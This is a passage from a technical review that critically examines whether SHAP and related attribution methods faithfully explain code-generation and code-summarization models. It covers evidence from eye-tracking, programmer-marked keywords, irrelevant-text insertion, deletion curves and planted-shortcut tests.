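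Zhang and colleagues credit the gaze data for the improvement, but the module also gives the model extra parameters that learn from the summaries. Training the same module on shuffled gaze, with each programmer's fixations moved to random tokens, could separate the two effects, but they don't report such a test. Another experiment suggests that the module's design matters a lot. When the module predicted only one region instead of three, the smaller Llama model scored at most 14.63, barely above its 14.31 without the module, although the gaze data came from the same recordings.

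EyeTrans, which added programmers' gaze data to a single Transformer block, reportedly improved code summaries by up to 6.39%. *EyeMulator* (2025) is another attempt to make code models imitate human visual attention.

These gains don't contradict Li and colleagues' findings. Training on gaze can help because the model didn't already use that information, and a better summary doesn't show which tokens the original model relied on. Li and colleagues measured SHAP scores instead of attention, and they found no link between how well those scores matched people's focus and how complete the summaries were. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the earlier study when they describe it as showing that neural attention diverges from developers' focus and leads to incomplete summaries.

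Training can also make a model's attention weights resemble human gaze. Su and McMillan trained a model with about 350 million parameters to align its attention with programmers' gaze. On one set of Java methods, its attention had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with programmers' gaze, while one programmer's gaze had a correlation of 0.38 with the others'. Su and McMillan explain that the model learns the average pattern, while each programmer has her own habits. But training can produce this match whether or not the model's output depends on the same words, so the match is even weaker evidence about which words the model uses.

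### Newer models

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Li and colleagues' study on newer models. The closest is another experiment by Su and McMillan, who asked GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict the next five or six tokens a programmer would look at. When people were reading the code, 4% to 5% of the two models' predictions were right, compared with 22% to 23% for the small model trained on gaze. When people were writing their summaries, Haiku got 17% to 19% right, close to the trained model's 21% to 22%.

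This measures whether a model can predict people's eye movements, which is a different skill from summarizing code. A model could rely on exactly the same tokens as a programmer and still fail to predict the order in which she looked at them. The two models are also the small, cheap versions in their families.

A real replication could reuse the existing eye-tracking recordings for any model that can read Java. The main burden would be the queries, about 34,000 per model for 68 methods at the default budget of SHAP's Partition explainer. Researchers should report the correlation for every method, significant or not, and include at least one open-weight model, scored both with and without a similarity model.

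## Do SHAP scores match the words programmers mark as important for writing code?

SHAP scores match the words programmers mark as important only slightly, if at all. Kou and colleagues had programmers mark the essential words in descriptions of programming tasks, then checked how many of SHAP's top-ranked words were among them. About a third were, which is close to what choosing words at random would probably give. Yet students who compared SHAP's highlights with those of two other methods liked SHAP's best.

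The words programmers mark show what they consider important more directly than eye tracking does, but comparing SHAP scores with those words still tests whether the explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### How the programmers marked the words

The descriptions came from two public sets of Python tasks, 164 from OpenAI's HumanEval and 974 from Google's MBPP. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Python experience, marked the words they considered essential to solving each task. After the first 20 descriptions, they compared their choices and settled on four kinds of keyword: data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "all" or "first". Properties made up 45% of the marks and data types less than 3%.

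The two annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed their differences. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.68 on the first 20 descriptions to 0.73 on the MBPP tasks. The final descriptions average 29.6 words, 7 of them marked as important.

Kou and colleagues then scored the words with six methods based on attention weights, four based on gradients and two based on perturbation. One of the perturbation methods was SHAP, with a budget of 50 altered descriptions per task. The other, BERT masking, works as follows:

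1. Hide one word and have BERT guess what belongs there.
2. Put BERT's guess into the description and have the code model write the program again.
3. Compare the new program with the original one using BLEU. The less their text overlaps, the more important the word.
4. Repeat this for every word.

BERT masking is a form of leave-one-out scoring, since it changes one word and keeps the rest, and it also keeps the description readable. *Double Trouble* (2021) notes that LIME, which deletes about half of the words at a time, often leaves text with serious grammatical errors. SHAP's deletions can also cause such errors.

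Like other text comparisons, BLEU can miss a reversal of meaning. If replacing "largest" with "smallest" only changes `return max(numbers)` to `return min(numbers)`, "largest" gets a low SHAP score.

### Measuring the agreement

To compare a ranking with the marks, Kou and colleagues took the top 5, 10 or 20 tokens and treated them as the model's choice. If a marked word consisted of several model tokens, all of them counted as marked. Suppose a description has 20 tokens, the programmers marked 7 of them, and a method's top five includes 2 of those 7. Precision is the share of the method's choices that people marked, here 2/5. Recall is the share of the marked tokens that the method found, here 2/7. F1 combines the two:

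$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.29}{0.40 + 0.29} \approx 0.33$$

A list of five can't contain all seven marked tokens, so the best possible F1 in this example is 0.83.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of tokens on which the people and the method disagree. They disagree on 8 of the 20 tokens (5 that only the people chose and 3 that only the method chose), so $D_o$ is 0.40. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 40 differ, which is 0.43. Alpha is therefore 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

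An F1 of 33% is only slightly better than chance. Five tokens picked at random would include 1.75 marked ones on average, for an F1 of about 29%.

The table shows the averages over the five open models in the study. Ranges cover the methods of each kind:

| Method | Top 5: F1 | Top 5: alpha | Top 10: F1 | Top 10: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Gradients (four methods) | 37.5–38.3% | 0.20–0.22 | 46.0–47.9% | 0.28–0.31 |
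| Attention weights (six methods) | 24.4–33.2% | 0.00–0.12 | 39.8–47.2% | 0.14–0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |

SHAP ranked eighth of the twelve methods by F1 at the top five and eleventh at the top ten. Kou and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods match people better than the other methods do, but this is true only of BERT masking. All four gradient methods beat even BERT masking at the top ten when measured by alpha.

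Some of BERT masking's success may come from BERT itself. In "find the largest number in a list", BERT can easily guess "the" and "in" when they are masked, so the description stays the same and these words usually score zero. "Largest" is harder to guess, so it is more likely to get a nonzero score. Programmers also tend to mark words like "largest" and skip words like "the". One could test this by ranking the words by how hard they are for BERT to guess, without running a code model. If that ranking matched the programmers' marks equally well, the 45.7% would be weak evidence about the code models.

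### SHAP's top words are no better than the rest

For SHAP, the results for each model show two odd patterns:

| Model | Tasks solved at first try | Precision, top 5 | Precision, top 10 | Precision, top 20 | F1, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.58% | 33.2% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| PolyCoder | 5.59% | 34.4% | 33.5% | 33.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-J | 11.62% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 30.3% |
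| InCoder | 15.20% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| CodeGen | 23.70% | 33.0% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 34.7% | 34.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

First, SHAP's precision stays near 33% however long the list is, so its top five words match the programmers' marks hardly more often than its next fifteen. If SHAP put the marked words near the top, precision would be highest for the top five and fall as the list grew. BERT masking shows this pattern. Its precision for CodeGen falls from 52% for the top five words to 42% for the top ten and 37% for the top twenty.

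Second, all six models get nearly the same F1, although GPT-4 solved almost 19 times as many tasks as CodeParrot. The models are all old now, but their abilities vary widely.

Rankings that were mostly noise would produce both patterns, because a random list has the same expected precision at any length and the same expected F1 score whichever model it is supposed to explain. So the similar F1 scores aren't evidence that the six models rely on the same words.

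The budget of 50 queries is the most obvious source of noise. It is enough for BERT masking, which needs about one query per word, but in Yang and colleagues' test, two runs of Kernel SHAP barely agreed even with 200 samples. If Kou and colleagues used the library's default Partition explainer instead of Kernel SHAP, 50 queries would divide a description into roughly eight groups of tokens with tied scores. In a 93-word description, each group would have about 12 words, so the top five words could all be neighbors from one group.

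Adding each word's scores for the different output tokens without dropping the signs may also have hurt the match. If "largest" makes `max` more likely and an opening comment less likely by the same amount, its total score is zero.

Another possible explanation, besides noise, is that weak models rely on the right words but fail to turn them into a working program. Agreement with people would then have little to do with success. But that wouldn't explain why SHAP's top five are no better than its top twenty.

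### What random choices would score

Kou and colleagues don't report how well a random ranking would match the words programmers marked. One could estimate this without querying the model again by shuffling the SHAP scores within each description, recomputing the F1, and repeating this a thousand times. If SHAP's F1 of 30.6% fell within the range of the shuffled results, its rankings would contain no detectable information about what people marked.

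An earlier version of the study, *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), allows a rough estimate of the precision of random choices. It covered only the HumanEval tasks, whose descriptions averaged 93.2 words, 12.9 of them marked. If those figures still hold, the MBPP descriptions must average about 19 words, 6 of them marked, to produce the overall averages of 29.6 words and 7 marked words. Random choices would then have a precision of about 32% on MBPP and 14% on HumanEval, or 29% over all the tasks.

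SHAP's 33% is a little higher than the estimated 29%, but the estimate is based on words, while the study counted model tokens. Marked words such as "ascending" are probably longer than unmarked words such as "the", so tokenizers are more likely to split them. The share of marked tokens would then be above 29%, which could account for the rest of the gap.

SHAP's alphas of 0.11 and 0.18 are somewhat more encouraging, since both are above the chance level of 0. But the paper doesn't say whether they were calculated for each description separately or for all of them together. Pooling the descriptions would raise alpha, because both people and a top-ten list select a large share of the tokens in a short description and a small share in a long one. With the average lengths above, random lists would get a pooled alpha of about 0.05 at the top five and 0.08 at the top ten. SHAP therefore probably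 does slightly better than chance, but not by enough to be very useful.

The short MBPP descriptions also make the top-20 results nearly meaningless. A list of 20 tokens covers almost all of a 19-word description, so it will include most of the marked words however the tokens are ranked. This is why all twelve methods have average F1 scores between 48% and 52% for the top 20.

### SHAP did better in the 2023 version

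In the earlier version, SHAP performed best of the same twelve methods. Its top ten words covered about 26% of the marked words for each of the five models. Ten words chosen at random from a description of median length (78 words) would cover about 13%, so SHAP did roughly twice as well as chance.

At least three things changed between the versions. The 2023 study used SHAP's default settings, which normally allow far more than 50 queries. It used only HumanEval, whose descriptions are long and contain many unimportant words to avoid. It also ranked whole words by adding up the scores of their tokens, while the later version ranked tokens individually. Adding up the scores tends to favor long words, which people may mark more often anyway.

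Kou and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which change mattered most. Running SHAP on the same descriptions with 50 queries and then with 2,000 would at least show how much the number of queries contributed. For now, the newer result is evidence against SHAP with 50 queries, but it doesn't show that SHAP in general can't find the words people consider important.

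### Why students liked SHAP's highlights

For the user study, 22 computer science students read eight task descriptions along with CodeGen's programs. Each description appeared with three sets of highlights, one from SHAP, one from a gradient method and one from attention weights. The highlights marked each method's top ten tokens, and the students didn't know which method was which. They rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree):

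| Statement | SHAP | Gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highlights match my own attention | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.62 |
| I want to see them when I use such models | 5.04 | 4.56 | 3.48 |

SHAP scored 0.59 points higher than the gradient method and 1.26 points higher than attention weights on the remaining statement, that the highlights explain why the model succeeded or failed.

These ratings seem to conflict with SHAP's poor agreement with the marked words. However, the 2023 version has the same ratings, so the students probably saw highlights made with SHAP's default settings. In the older measurements, which used those settings, CodeGen's top ten words covered 26.8% of the marked words when ranked by SHAP and 13.3% when ranked by the gradient method, which matches the students' preference. In the 2024 results for CodeGen, the gradient method has the higher F1, at 49.2% to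 SHAP's 41.1%.

This history is also why BERT masking, which did best in 2024, wasn't among the three methods the students could choose from.

People can also like a set of highlights that misses most of the words they would have marked, because they only have to judge the highlighted words rather than choose from the whole description. In the 2023 version, 47% of the words SHAP selected for CodeGen were nouns, close to the programmers' 44%. It selected numbers about twice as often as the programmers did and adjectives and adverbs less often. Highlighted nouns and numbers look sensible in a programming task, even if an essential word such as "ascending" is not highlighted. The ratings also depend on which methods SHAP was compared with, and there were only two others.

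The paper is unclear about one of those competitors, the attention highlights. Its description of the design gives their source as CODING_last, which uses only the model's last layer, but the results section gives it as CODING_all, which adds up all the layers. In the 2023 measurements for CodeGen, the top ten words from CODING_last covered just 2.5% of the marked words, compared with 10.8% for CODING_all. If the students saw CODING_last, the attention method that SHAP beat was a very weak one.

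SHAP's lead over the gradient method is also uncertain. The p-value was 0.05 for both statements in the table. The test used assumes that a different group of people rated each method, but the same 22 students rated all three.

Fourteen of the 22 said they still did not trust the model after seeing the explanations. One wanted to know which words in the description led to which parts of the program. SHAP computes this before the scores are added up, so a tool could show it by highlighting the description separately for each line of code.

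### Can the scores explain coding errors?

If a model ignores the word "ascending" and sorts a list the wrong way, a low score for that word might explain the mistake. Kou and colleagues looked for such cases in 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. They used the scores from BERT masking, not SHAP, and judged that attention could explain 57 of the errors, or 27%:

| Explanation | Errors |
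|---|---|
| Low scores for words that describe a property | 13 |
| Low scores for words that name a data type | 7 |
| Low scores for a condition | 6 |
| Low scores for an operation | 6 |
| High score for the right word, but wrong code | 25 |

In one example, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's program required at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" was among those with the highest SHAP scores, which plausibly explains the error.

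Low scores don't seem to explain the largest group of errors. CodeGen was asked to compute a Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set into subsets, but it wrote a program for factorials, even though the word "bell" had a high score. The model probably didn't know what a Bell number was. The high score only makes it less likely that the model overlooked the word. Without this group, low scores explain 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%.

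Even that figure needs a comparison with correct programs. On average, BERT masking's top five tokens for CodeGen included only 43% of the words programmers marked as important. Most descriptions therefore contain important words with low scores, and anyone trying to explain an error can usually point to one of them. If the top five omitted these words just as often when CodeGen got the task right, the omissions wouldn't explain its errors. Kou and colleagues don't report this comparison. A direct test would be to restate the overlooked condition more prominently and see whether the model then wrote the right program.

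For GPT-4, the scores explained only 3 of 39 errors. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models interpret prompts differently from people. They also point to GPT-4's low agreement with the marked words under BERT masking, where its F1 at the top five was 30.0%, compared with 44% to 47% for the other models. But under SHAP, GPT-4 had the highest F1 of the six. A simpler explanation for the BERT masking result could be that a strong model can often work out what a description means despite one wrong word, and that its programs may vary between calls even when the description stays the same.

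The share of errors explained also depends on how one classifies the errors. *Do Code Generation Models Think Like Us* (2024), a conference abstract that appears to be from the same project, reports that two attention patterns explained 35% of 273 errors.

*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) attributes errors to fading attention to the prompt. In five code models, the share of attention weight on the user's prompt fell as the program grew longer, and incorrect programs were longer on average than correct ones for tasks of the same difficulty. But the extra length could be a result of the error rather than its cause, since a model that has misinterpreted a task may write more code because its approach is wrong.

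### Newer models and bug reports

The closest study of newer models concerns bug reports instead of task descriptions. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B a faulty function and a bug report, and asked them to repair the function. The study used 319 real bugs in Python and Java projects.

They divided each report into at most six sections, such as the bug description and the software version, and ran Kernel SHAP on the sections. Six sections have only 64 subsets, which avoids the problem of a small sampling budget. For all three models, the bug description received a larger share of the credit in successful repairs than in failed ones. A randomly chosen successful repair by Claude has a higher score for that section than a randomly chosen failed one about 77% of the time, ignoring ties. The version information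 received more credit in failed repairs.

Part of this could come from how the reports are built. Ehsani and colleagues rescaled the scores in each report to add up to 100. Every report has a bug description, but only 98 have version information and 133 have steps for reproducing the bug. When a report has only a description, the description gets the full 100 if it has any effect. If bugs with such reports were easier to fix, the description would score higher in successful repairs even if the model processed every report in the same way.

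For the comparison with people, four developers rated the sections of 100 reports and quoted the most important phrases. Here Ehsani and colleagues didn't use SHAP. They masked one component at a time, only for Qwen3-32B, and measured how much the repair changed. The agreement was higher when the repair succeeded:

| Agreement with developers | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over sections | 0.60 | 0.34 |
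| Precision, top 10 phrases | 37% | 16% |

So on this task, a model that relied on the same parts of a report as developers was more likely to fix the bug. The 2023 version of the marked-word study found no link between a model's accuracy and its agreement with people, but it compared only five models. With so few, a link would have been statistically significant only if ranking the models by accuracy and by agreement had produced exactly the same order.

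The link doesn't show that reading like a developer causes better repairs, because a clearly written report makes it easier both to fix the bug and to agree on which part matters. The section correlations are also crude. Reports in the full set average only 2.4 sections, and a rank correlation over two sections without ties can only be 1 or −1.

In 64 of the 319 reports, masking any single component left Qwen's repair unchanged. The model may have needed only the faulty function, or it may have found the masked information elsewhere in the report, which leave-one-out scoring can't detect.

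## Do SHAP scores pass tests in which the right answer is known?

FeatureSHAP, a variant of SHAP for software engineering, assigns very low scores to irrelevant sentences that researchers insert into a prompt. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the way the researchers chose their test cases makes a low score almost inevitable. A harder test would use a model that researchers already know relies on a particular feature of the input.

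In a known-answer test, researchers know what the model relies on, so they can check whether SHAP describes it correctly. If they train a model to decide by a single variable name and SHAP ranks a semicolon first, SHAP is wrong, regardless of what a programmer would have highlighted. Comparing SHAP's rankings with people's choices doesn't show whether SHAP is right, because what the model relies on remains unknown.

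The known answer must also be for the same quantity that the scores measure. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many partly hidden inputs, so knowing how the model's output changes when the feature is removed from the full input isn't enough to determine what its score should be.

### How FeatureSHAP works

Vitale and colleagues released FeatureSHAP in December 2025 and published a journal version in August 2026. They built it on TokenSHAP, but it scores larger features than single tokens. It has three parts, which users can adapt to their task:

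- The splitter divides the input into features. For code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each top-level statement in its body. For a task description, GPT-4.1-mini cuts the text into meaningful pieces, and the software checks that they add up to the exact original.
- The modifier hides a feature by deleting it.
- The comparator rates the similarity of the new output to the original one from 0 to 1.

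With this splitter, `isEven` would have only two features, its declaration and its return statement. A loop and everything inside it would be a single feature.

The comparator for generated code is CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording, syntax trees and data flow (which values feed into which variables). For summaries it is BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in context. Vitale and colleagues decided against checking whether generated programs pass their tests, because the original and altered programs might both fail and would then look the same.

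The method was tried on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, all of them now old. The models wrote Python programs for the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench and summarized 846 Python functions from CodeSearchNet.

Letting a language model choose the features adds another source of variation. For the journal version, Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on every BigCodeBench task. On average, the most common division appeared in 86% of the runs, but for the least stable task it appeared in only 20%. Someone who reruns FeatureSHAP on such a task may therefore get scores for different pieces of text.

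### Inserting irrelevant text

Vitale and colleagues added a nonsense sentence at a random position in each prompt to create a feature that should get no credit. One example was "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive." They kept a prompt only if the addition left every character of the model's output unchanged. They then ran FeatureSHAP and recorded the noise score, which is the share of the credit that went to the added sentence.

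In a second version of the test, the added text came from another task in the same dataset, so it was harder to dismiss as nonsense. For example, an instruction to implement binary search might appear in a task about editing text.

The table gives the range of mean noise scores over the four models. Lower is better, and the scores in each prompt add up to 1:

| Added text | Method | Writing code | Summarizing |
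|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.017–0.049 |
| Nonsense | TokenSHAP | 0.044–0.102 | 0.041–0.097 |
| Nonsense | Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.173–0.194 |
| From another task | FeatureSHAP | 0.009–0.025 | 0.017–0.035 |
| From another task | GPT-5-mini's judgment | 0.014–0.028 | 0.022–0.031 |
| From another task | TokenSHAP | 0.067–0.107 | 0.049–0.123 |
| From another task | Random scores | 0.146–0.170 | 0.163–0.190 |

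FeatureSHAP's median noise score was 0 in every test.

Random scores are a very weak baseline. If $n$ random scores add up to 1, each averages $1/n$, so FeatureSHAP does better than random just by giving the added text a score below $1/n$.

The filter also removed most of the prompts. Vitale and colleagues had already excluded inputs with more than 12 features, which left roughly 990 programming tasks and 795 functions. Of these, only about 13% to 40% passed the filter when a nonsense sentence was added, depending on the model and task, and 5% to 23% passed when text from another task was added. In most cases the addition was followed by some change in the model's output, though GPT-4.1-nano may also have changed its answer by chance. The noise scores therefore cover only the prompts for which the output stayed the same.

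### Why a score of zero is almost guaranteed

Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0, but they say they excluded long inputs to make computing exact Shapley values feasible. These statements conflict because TokenSHAP's procedure uses only the prompts with one feature removed when the ratio is 0, whereas exact values require every subset of features.

The journal version suggests that the scores came from the leave-one-out prompts. In it, Vitale and colleagues describe a ratio of 0 as using only the "essential" combinations, TokenSHAP's term for prompts with exactly one token missing. They report an average of about seven altered prompts per programming task and five per function. The averages for random scores imply that a typical input had five or six features, including the added one. Computing exact Shapley values for five features would take 32 subsets.

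If the noise test used leave-one-out prompts, its result was largely determined before FeatureSHAP ran. Removing the zebra sentence restores the original prompt, and the filter kept only cases where the prompts with and without that sentence gave the same output. The similarity is therefore 1 unless the model gives a different answer when run again.

Suppose the zebra sentence is in `isEven` as a comment, and the similarity is 0.6 without the declaration and 0.8 without the return statement. TokenSHAP's rule takes the average similarity of the prompts that include a feature and subtracts the similarity of the one that leaves it out:

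| Feature | Similarity without it | Raw score | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Return statement | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Zebra sentence | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

Each score in the last column is the raw score minus the lowest raw score, divided by the total of these differences, which is one way to get scores between 0 and 1. Since no similarity can exceed 1, no feature can have a lower raw score than the zebra sentence, so that sentence always gets 0 unless all the features tie.

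This would be true even with a very poor comparator. If the comparator looked only at the length of the summary, two identical summaries would still have a similarity of 1, and the zebra sentence would still get a score of zero. The declaration and the return statement could be in the wrong order without changing the noise score. The noise test also can't detect two problems that Vitale and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint: BERTScore may fail to recognize a valid paraphrase, and CodeBLEU may fail to recognize that two programs behave the same way.

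The few scores above zero could come from variation in the model's answers or from ties. If deleting any one feature leaves the output unchanged, every raw score is 0, and the software has to divide the credit by an arbitrary rule, such as giving each feature an equal share.

The comparison with TokenSHAP has a related problem. The filter ensures that removing the whole zebra sentence does nothing, but TokenSHAP removes one token at a time. Without "Zebras", the sentence begins "navigate labyrinthine caves", which reads like an instruction. If the model responds to it, TokenSHAP credits "Zebras", and Vitale and colleagues add that credit to the noise score. FeatureSHAP never tries this prompt. Its lower scores may therefore result more from which prompts the filter checked than from a better description of the model.

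### With exact values, zero may be the wrong answer

If Vitale and colleagues used exact Shapley values for the noise test, the filter doesn't guarantee the result, but a score above zero isn't necessarily a mistake either.

Suppose a prompt has two features, a request for a function that tests for even numbers and the zebra sentence. The model writes the same function whenever the request is visible, with or without the zebra sentence. It writes no code when neither feature is visible. When only the zebra sentence is visible, it writes a small program about zebras in caves, which has a CodeBLEU similarity of 0.2 to the original function because the two share some Python syntax.

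The zebra sentence adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.1. That is higher than any of FeatureSHAP's mean noise scores, yet it is the correct value for this model and comparator. Similarly, the return expression in the fallback example received credit for its effect when the name was missing.

A low exact score would still show that the added text had little effect on average, including when much of the prompt was missing. But to check whether FeatureSHAP computed the score correctly, a researcher has to compare it with the true Shapley value, not with zero. With up to 12 features, she could compute that value from at most 4,096 subsets.

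Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text are necessary but not sufficient, but they claim in their abstract that FeatureSHAP's explanations have higher fidelity than the baselines. The noise test can't support such a broad claim because it doesn't measure how well FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant features against each other.

### A judge that never queries the model

Vitale and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini assign the scores directly. Given the prompt, the output and the list of features, it had to divide a total score of 1 among the features. It couldn't hide any features or run the original model again.

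The results were close. FeatureSHAP had the lower mean noise score in five of the eight combinations of model and task, and GPT-5-mini had the lower mean in the other three. In statistical tests, FeatureSHAP did better in six combinations, and there was no clear difference in the other two. In one of the six, GPT-4.1-nano's summaries, FeatureSHAP had the higher mean (0.035 against 0.031) because a few of its scores were much larger than the rest, most of which were near zero.

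Vitale and colleagues argue that FeatureSHAP is preferable because GPT-5-mini can spot the added text by its content, without knowing whether the model depends on it. This is a fair criticism, but it is also a serious problem for the test. If a judge with no access to the model's behavior can do almost as well as FeatureSHAP, a good result is weak evidence that a method has captured that behavior.

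The discarded prompts, in which the output changed after the researchers added a sentence that looked irrelevant, would make a better test. Someone could rerun each prompt several times to rule out chance, keep the cases where the sentence consistently changes the output, and check whether a method gives the sentence credit, as a faithful one should. GPT-5-mini would probably still give the zebra sentence almost none, since it looks just as irrelevant as before.

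### The survey of 37 people

In the survey, 37 people rated FeatureSHAP's highlights for three programs and three summaries generated by GPT-4.1-nano. The participants came from the researchers' academic network, and 26 were doctoral or master's students. The median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were both 4 on each task, on a scale from 1 to 5.

For the faithfulness question, participants judged whether the most intensely highlighted parts were also the most important to the model's output. They saw only the input, the output and the scores. They could not find out what the model would have written without a given statement, so their answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

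In one example, the model summarized a function called `create_instance` as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to finish. The declaration got 45.53% of the credit, and a line that stores the operation's name got 0%. These scores look right because half the summary is in the function's name, but they would look equally right if the model had worked out the summary from the function calls in the body and would have written the same thing under any name.

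Some of the comments suggest that the highlights helped, though this is separate from whether the scores are correct. One participant said that seeing what the model emphasized would lead to a better prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the rest. That risk is greater if the scores are wrong, because a requirement with a low score may be one the model did follow.

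The survey had no comparison set of highlights either, so we can't tell whether people would have rated random or deliberately wrong ones much lower. A better test would be to have participants use the scores to predict how deleting a particular statement would change the output. Researchers could then run the model to check the predictions, and compare participants' accuracy with that of people who saw shuffled scores.

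### Deletion and insertion curves

Vitale and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether removing high-scoring features changes the output as predicted. Deletion curves are a common way to test this. The researcher removes the features one by one, starting with the highest score, and records the value function after each step. If the ranking is good, the value should fall quickly.

Here are three possible orders for the name N, the return expression R and the return type T, using the values from the original `isEven` example:

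| Order of deletion | Nothing deleted | One deleted | Two deleted | All deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, T | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| R, N, T | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| T, R, N | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.65 |

SHAP's order, which puts the name first, does best because it has the lowest average. An insertion curve instead starts with everything hidden and reveals the highest-scoring features first, so a high average is better. SHAP's order averages 0.65, and the order that starts with the return expression averages 0.60.

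Unlike the noise test, these curves depend on the order of the relevant features. They also come from the model's behavior, so nobody has to decide in advance which features ought to matter. But they are biased toward methods that hide features the same way the test does.

A deletion test can favor an explainer that ranks a token highly only because the code breaks without it. Suppose deleting the opening brace of `isEven` makes a chat model report a syntax error, and the similarity to the original summary falls to 0.4. Deleting the method's name lowers the similarity to 0.6, while renaming the method `m` lowers it only to 0.9. An explainer that deletes tokens will rank the brace above the name, while one that renames identifiers and leaves the syntax intact will rank the name first. The second explainer will do worse on the test, because a deletion curve that starts with the brace falls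 faster, even though the name gives the model information about the program and the brace only keeps the code valid.

The rest of the curve has the same problem. After a few deletions, the model receives fragments of code, and its output can change erratically, as in Rabin and colleagues' `onCreate` example. An erratic curve is hard to interpret as a measure of how much information remains.

The bias is even stronger for methods that choose tokens by the quantity the test measures. Khati and colleagues preferred such a method, greedy rationalization, to SHAP. It starts with no context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the model's prediction, until the chosen tokens alone are enough to produce that prediction. They argue that this makes the explanation faithful by design, and that SHAP does not guarantee faithfulness.

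The guarantee covers only sufficiency. If the name `isEven` is enough to produce the word "even", the method stops there and leaves out the return expression, even if the model uses both when both are visible. It can also pick the wrong tokens when tokens matter only in combination. If `%` and `2` each add nothing alone, the first step has no basis for choosing either. Greedy rationalization also has a built-in advantage on an insertion test, because every step picks the token that raises the probability most. Beating SHAP on that test would show that it is better at finding short sufficient inputs, which is useful, but not that it describes the model better in general.

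Researchers can reduce the bias by testing with a different mask from the one used to compute the scores. For example, they could compute SHAP scores for identifiers by deleting them, then check the ranking by renaming one at a time everywhere it appears. They should also plot the curve for random orders. Deleting half of a method will worsen almost any summary of it, so a falling curve is weak evidence for the ranking unless it falls faster than the random ones.

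### Models with a known shortcut

A researcher who trains a model can decide in advance what it will rely on. Suppose she trains a model to detect security flaws in C functions, and adds a harmless variable named `zeta` to every flawed function in the training data. The name is much easier to learn than the flaws, so the model will probably use it as a shortcut.

She then has to verify that it did, which she can do by adding `zeta` to safe functions and removing it from flawed ones. If the verdict changes with the variable in 99% of cases, she knows what the detector relies on, and SHAP should rank `zeta` first. In a function with 200 tokens, a random ranking would do so only 0.5% of the time, so this test is far more demanding than checking that a zebra sentence gets less than its equal share.

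The same setup can test how a method handles combinations. The detector might report a flaw when a function contains either `zeta` or `kappa`, or only when it contains both. Under either rule, `zeta` and `kappa` each have a Shapley value of half the total in a function that contains both. The researcher can therefore work out the values beforehand, then check whether the software's estimates match them and how many queries that takes.

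A researcher testing SHAP on a proprietary model can put a known rule in the prompt. She might tell the model to answer "yes" if the code contains a variable called `zeta` and "no" otherwise, check that it follows the instruction, and then hide parts of the code while leaving the instruction visible. One-word answers are also much easier to compare than longer outputs. If SHAP does not rank `zeta` highly here, she has little reason to trust its ranking when the model writes a summary.

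Success would be harder to generalize from, because finding a planted variable is about the easiest task for SHAP. The variable has a large effect that doesn't depend on the rest of the code, while a summary may depend a little on dozens of tokens. The planted variable should also resemble ordinary code, since a strange name might get a high score for other reasons.

SHAP can miss even a strong shortcut, as it did with Slack and colleagues' disguised classifiers, which were designed to behave differently on artificial records. An ordinary detector could behave this way by accident if it relies on `zeta` in complete functions but labels every fragment safe. The researcher should therefore also test the shortcut on masked code. If it works only on complete functions, a low Shapley value for `zeta` may be correct for the masked inputs but misleading about the real ones.

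### Finding the flaw and finding what the detector used

Real security flaws seem to offer a ready-made answer key, because the change that fixed a flaw usually shows which lines were at fault. One can then check whether those lines have the highest SHAP scores. Consider this C function:

```c
void copy(char *src) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, src);
}
```

The call to `strcpy` copies text into a 16-byte buffer without checking the text's length, so a long input will overwrite other memory. An explanation that ranks this line first correctly identifies the flaw, but it may not show what the detector used. The detector might have reported a flaw because of the name `copy` or the fixed-size array.

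Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, compared ten explanation methods on vulnerability detectors and found that all were poor at picking out the vulnerable lines. They attribute this partly to the explanation methods and partly to irrelevant patterns that the detectors had learned. If a detector relies on such a pattern, an explanation that misses the vulnerable lines may be the correct one.

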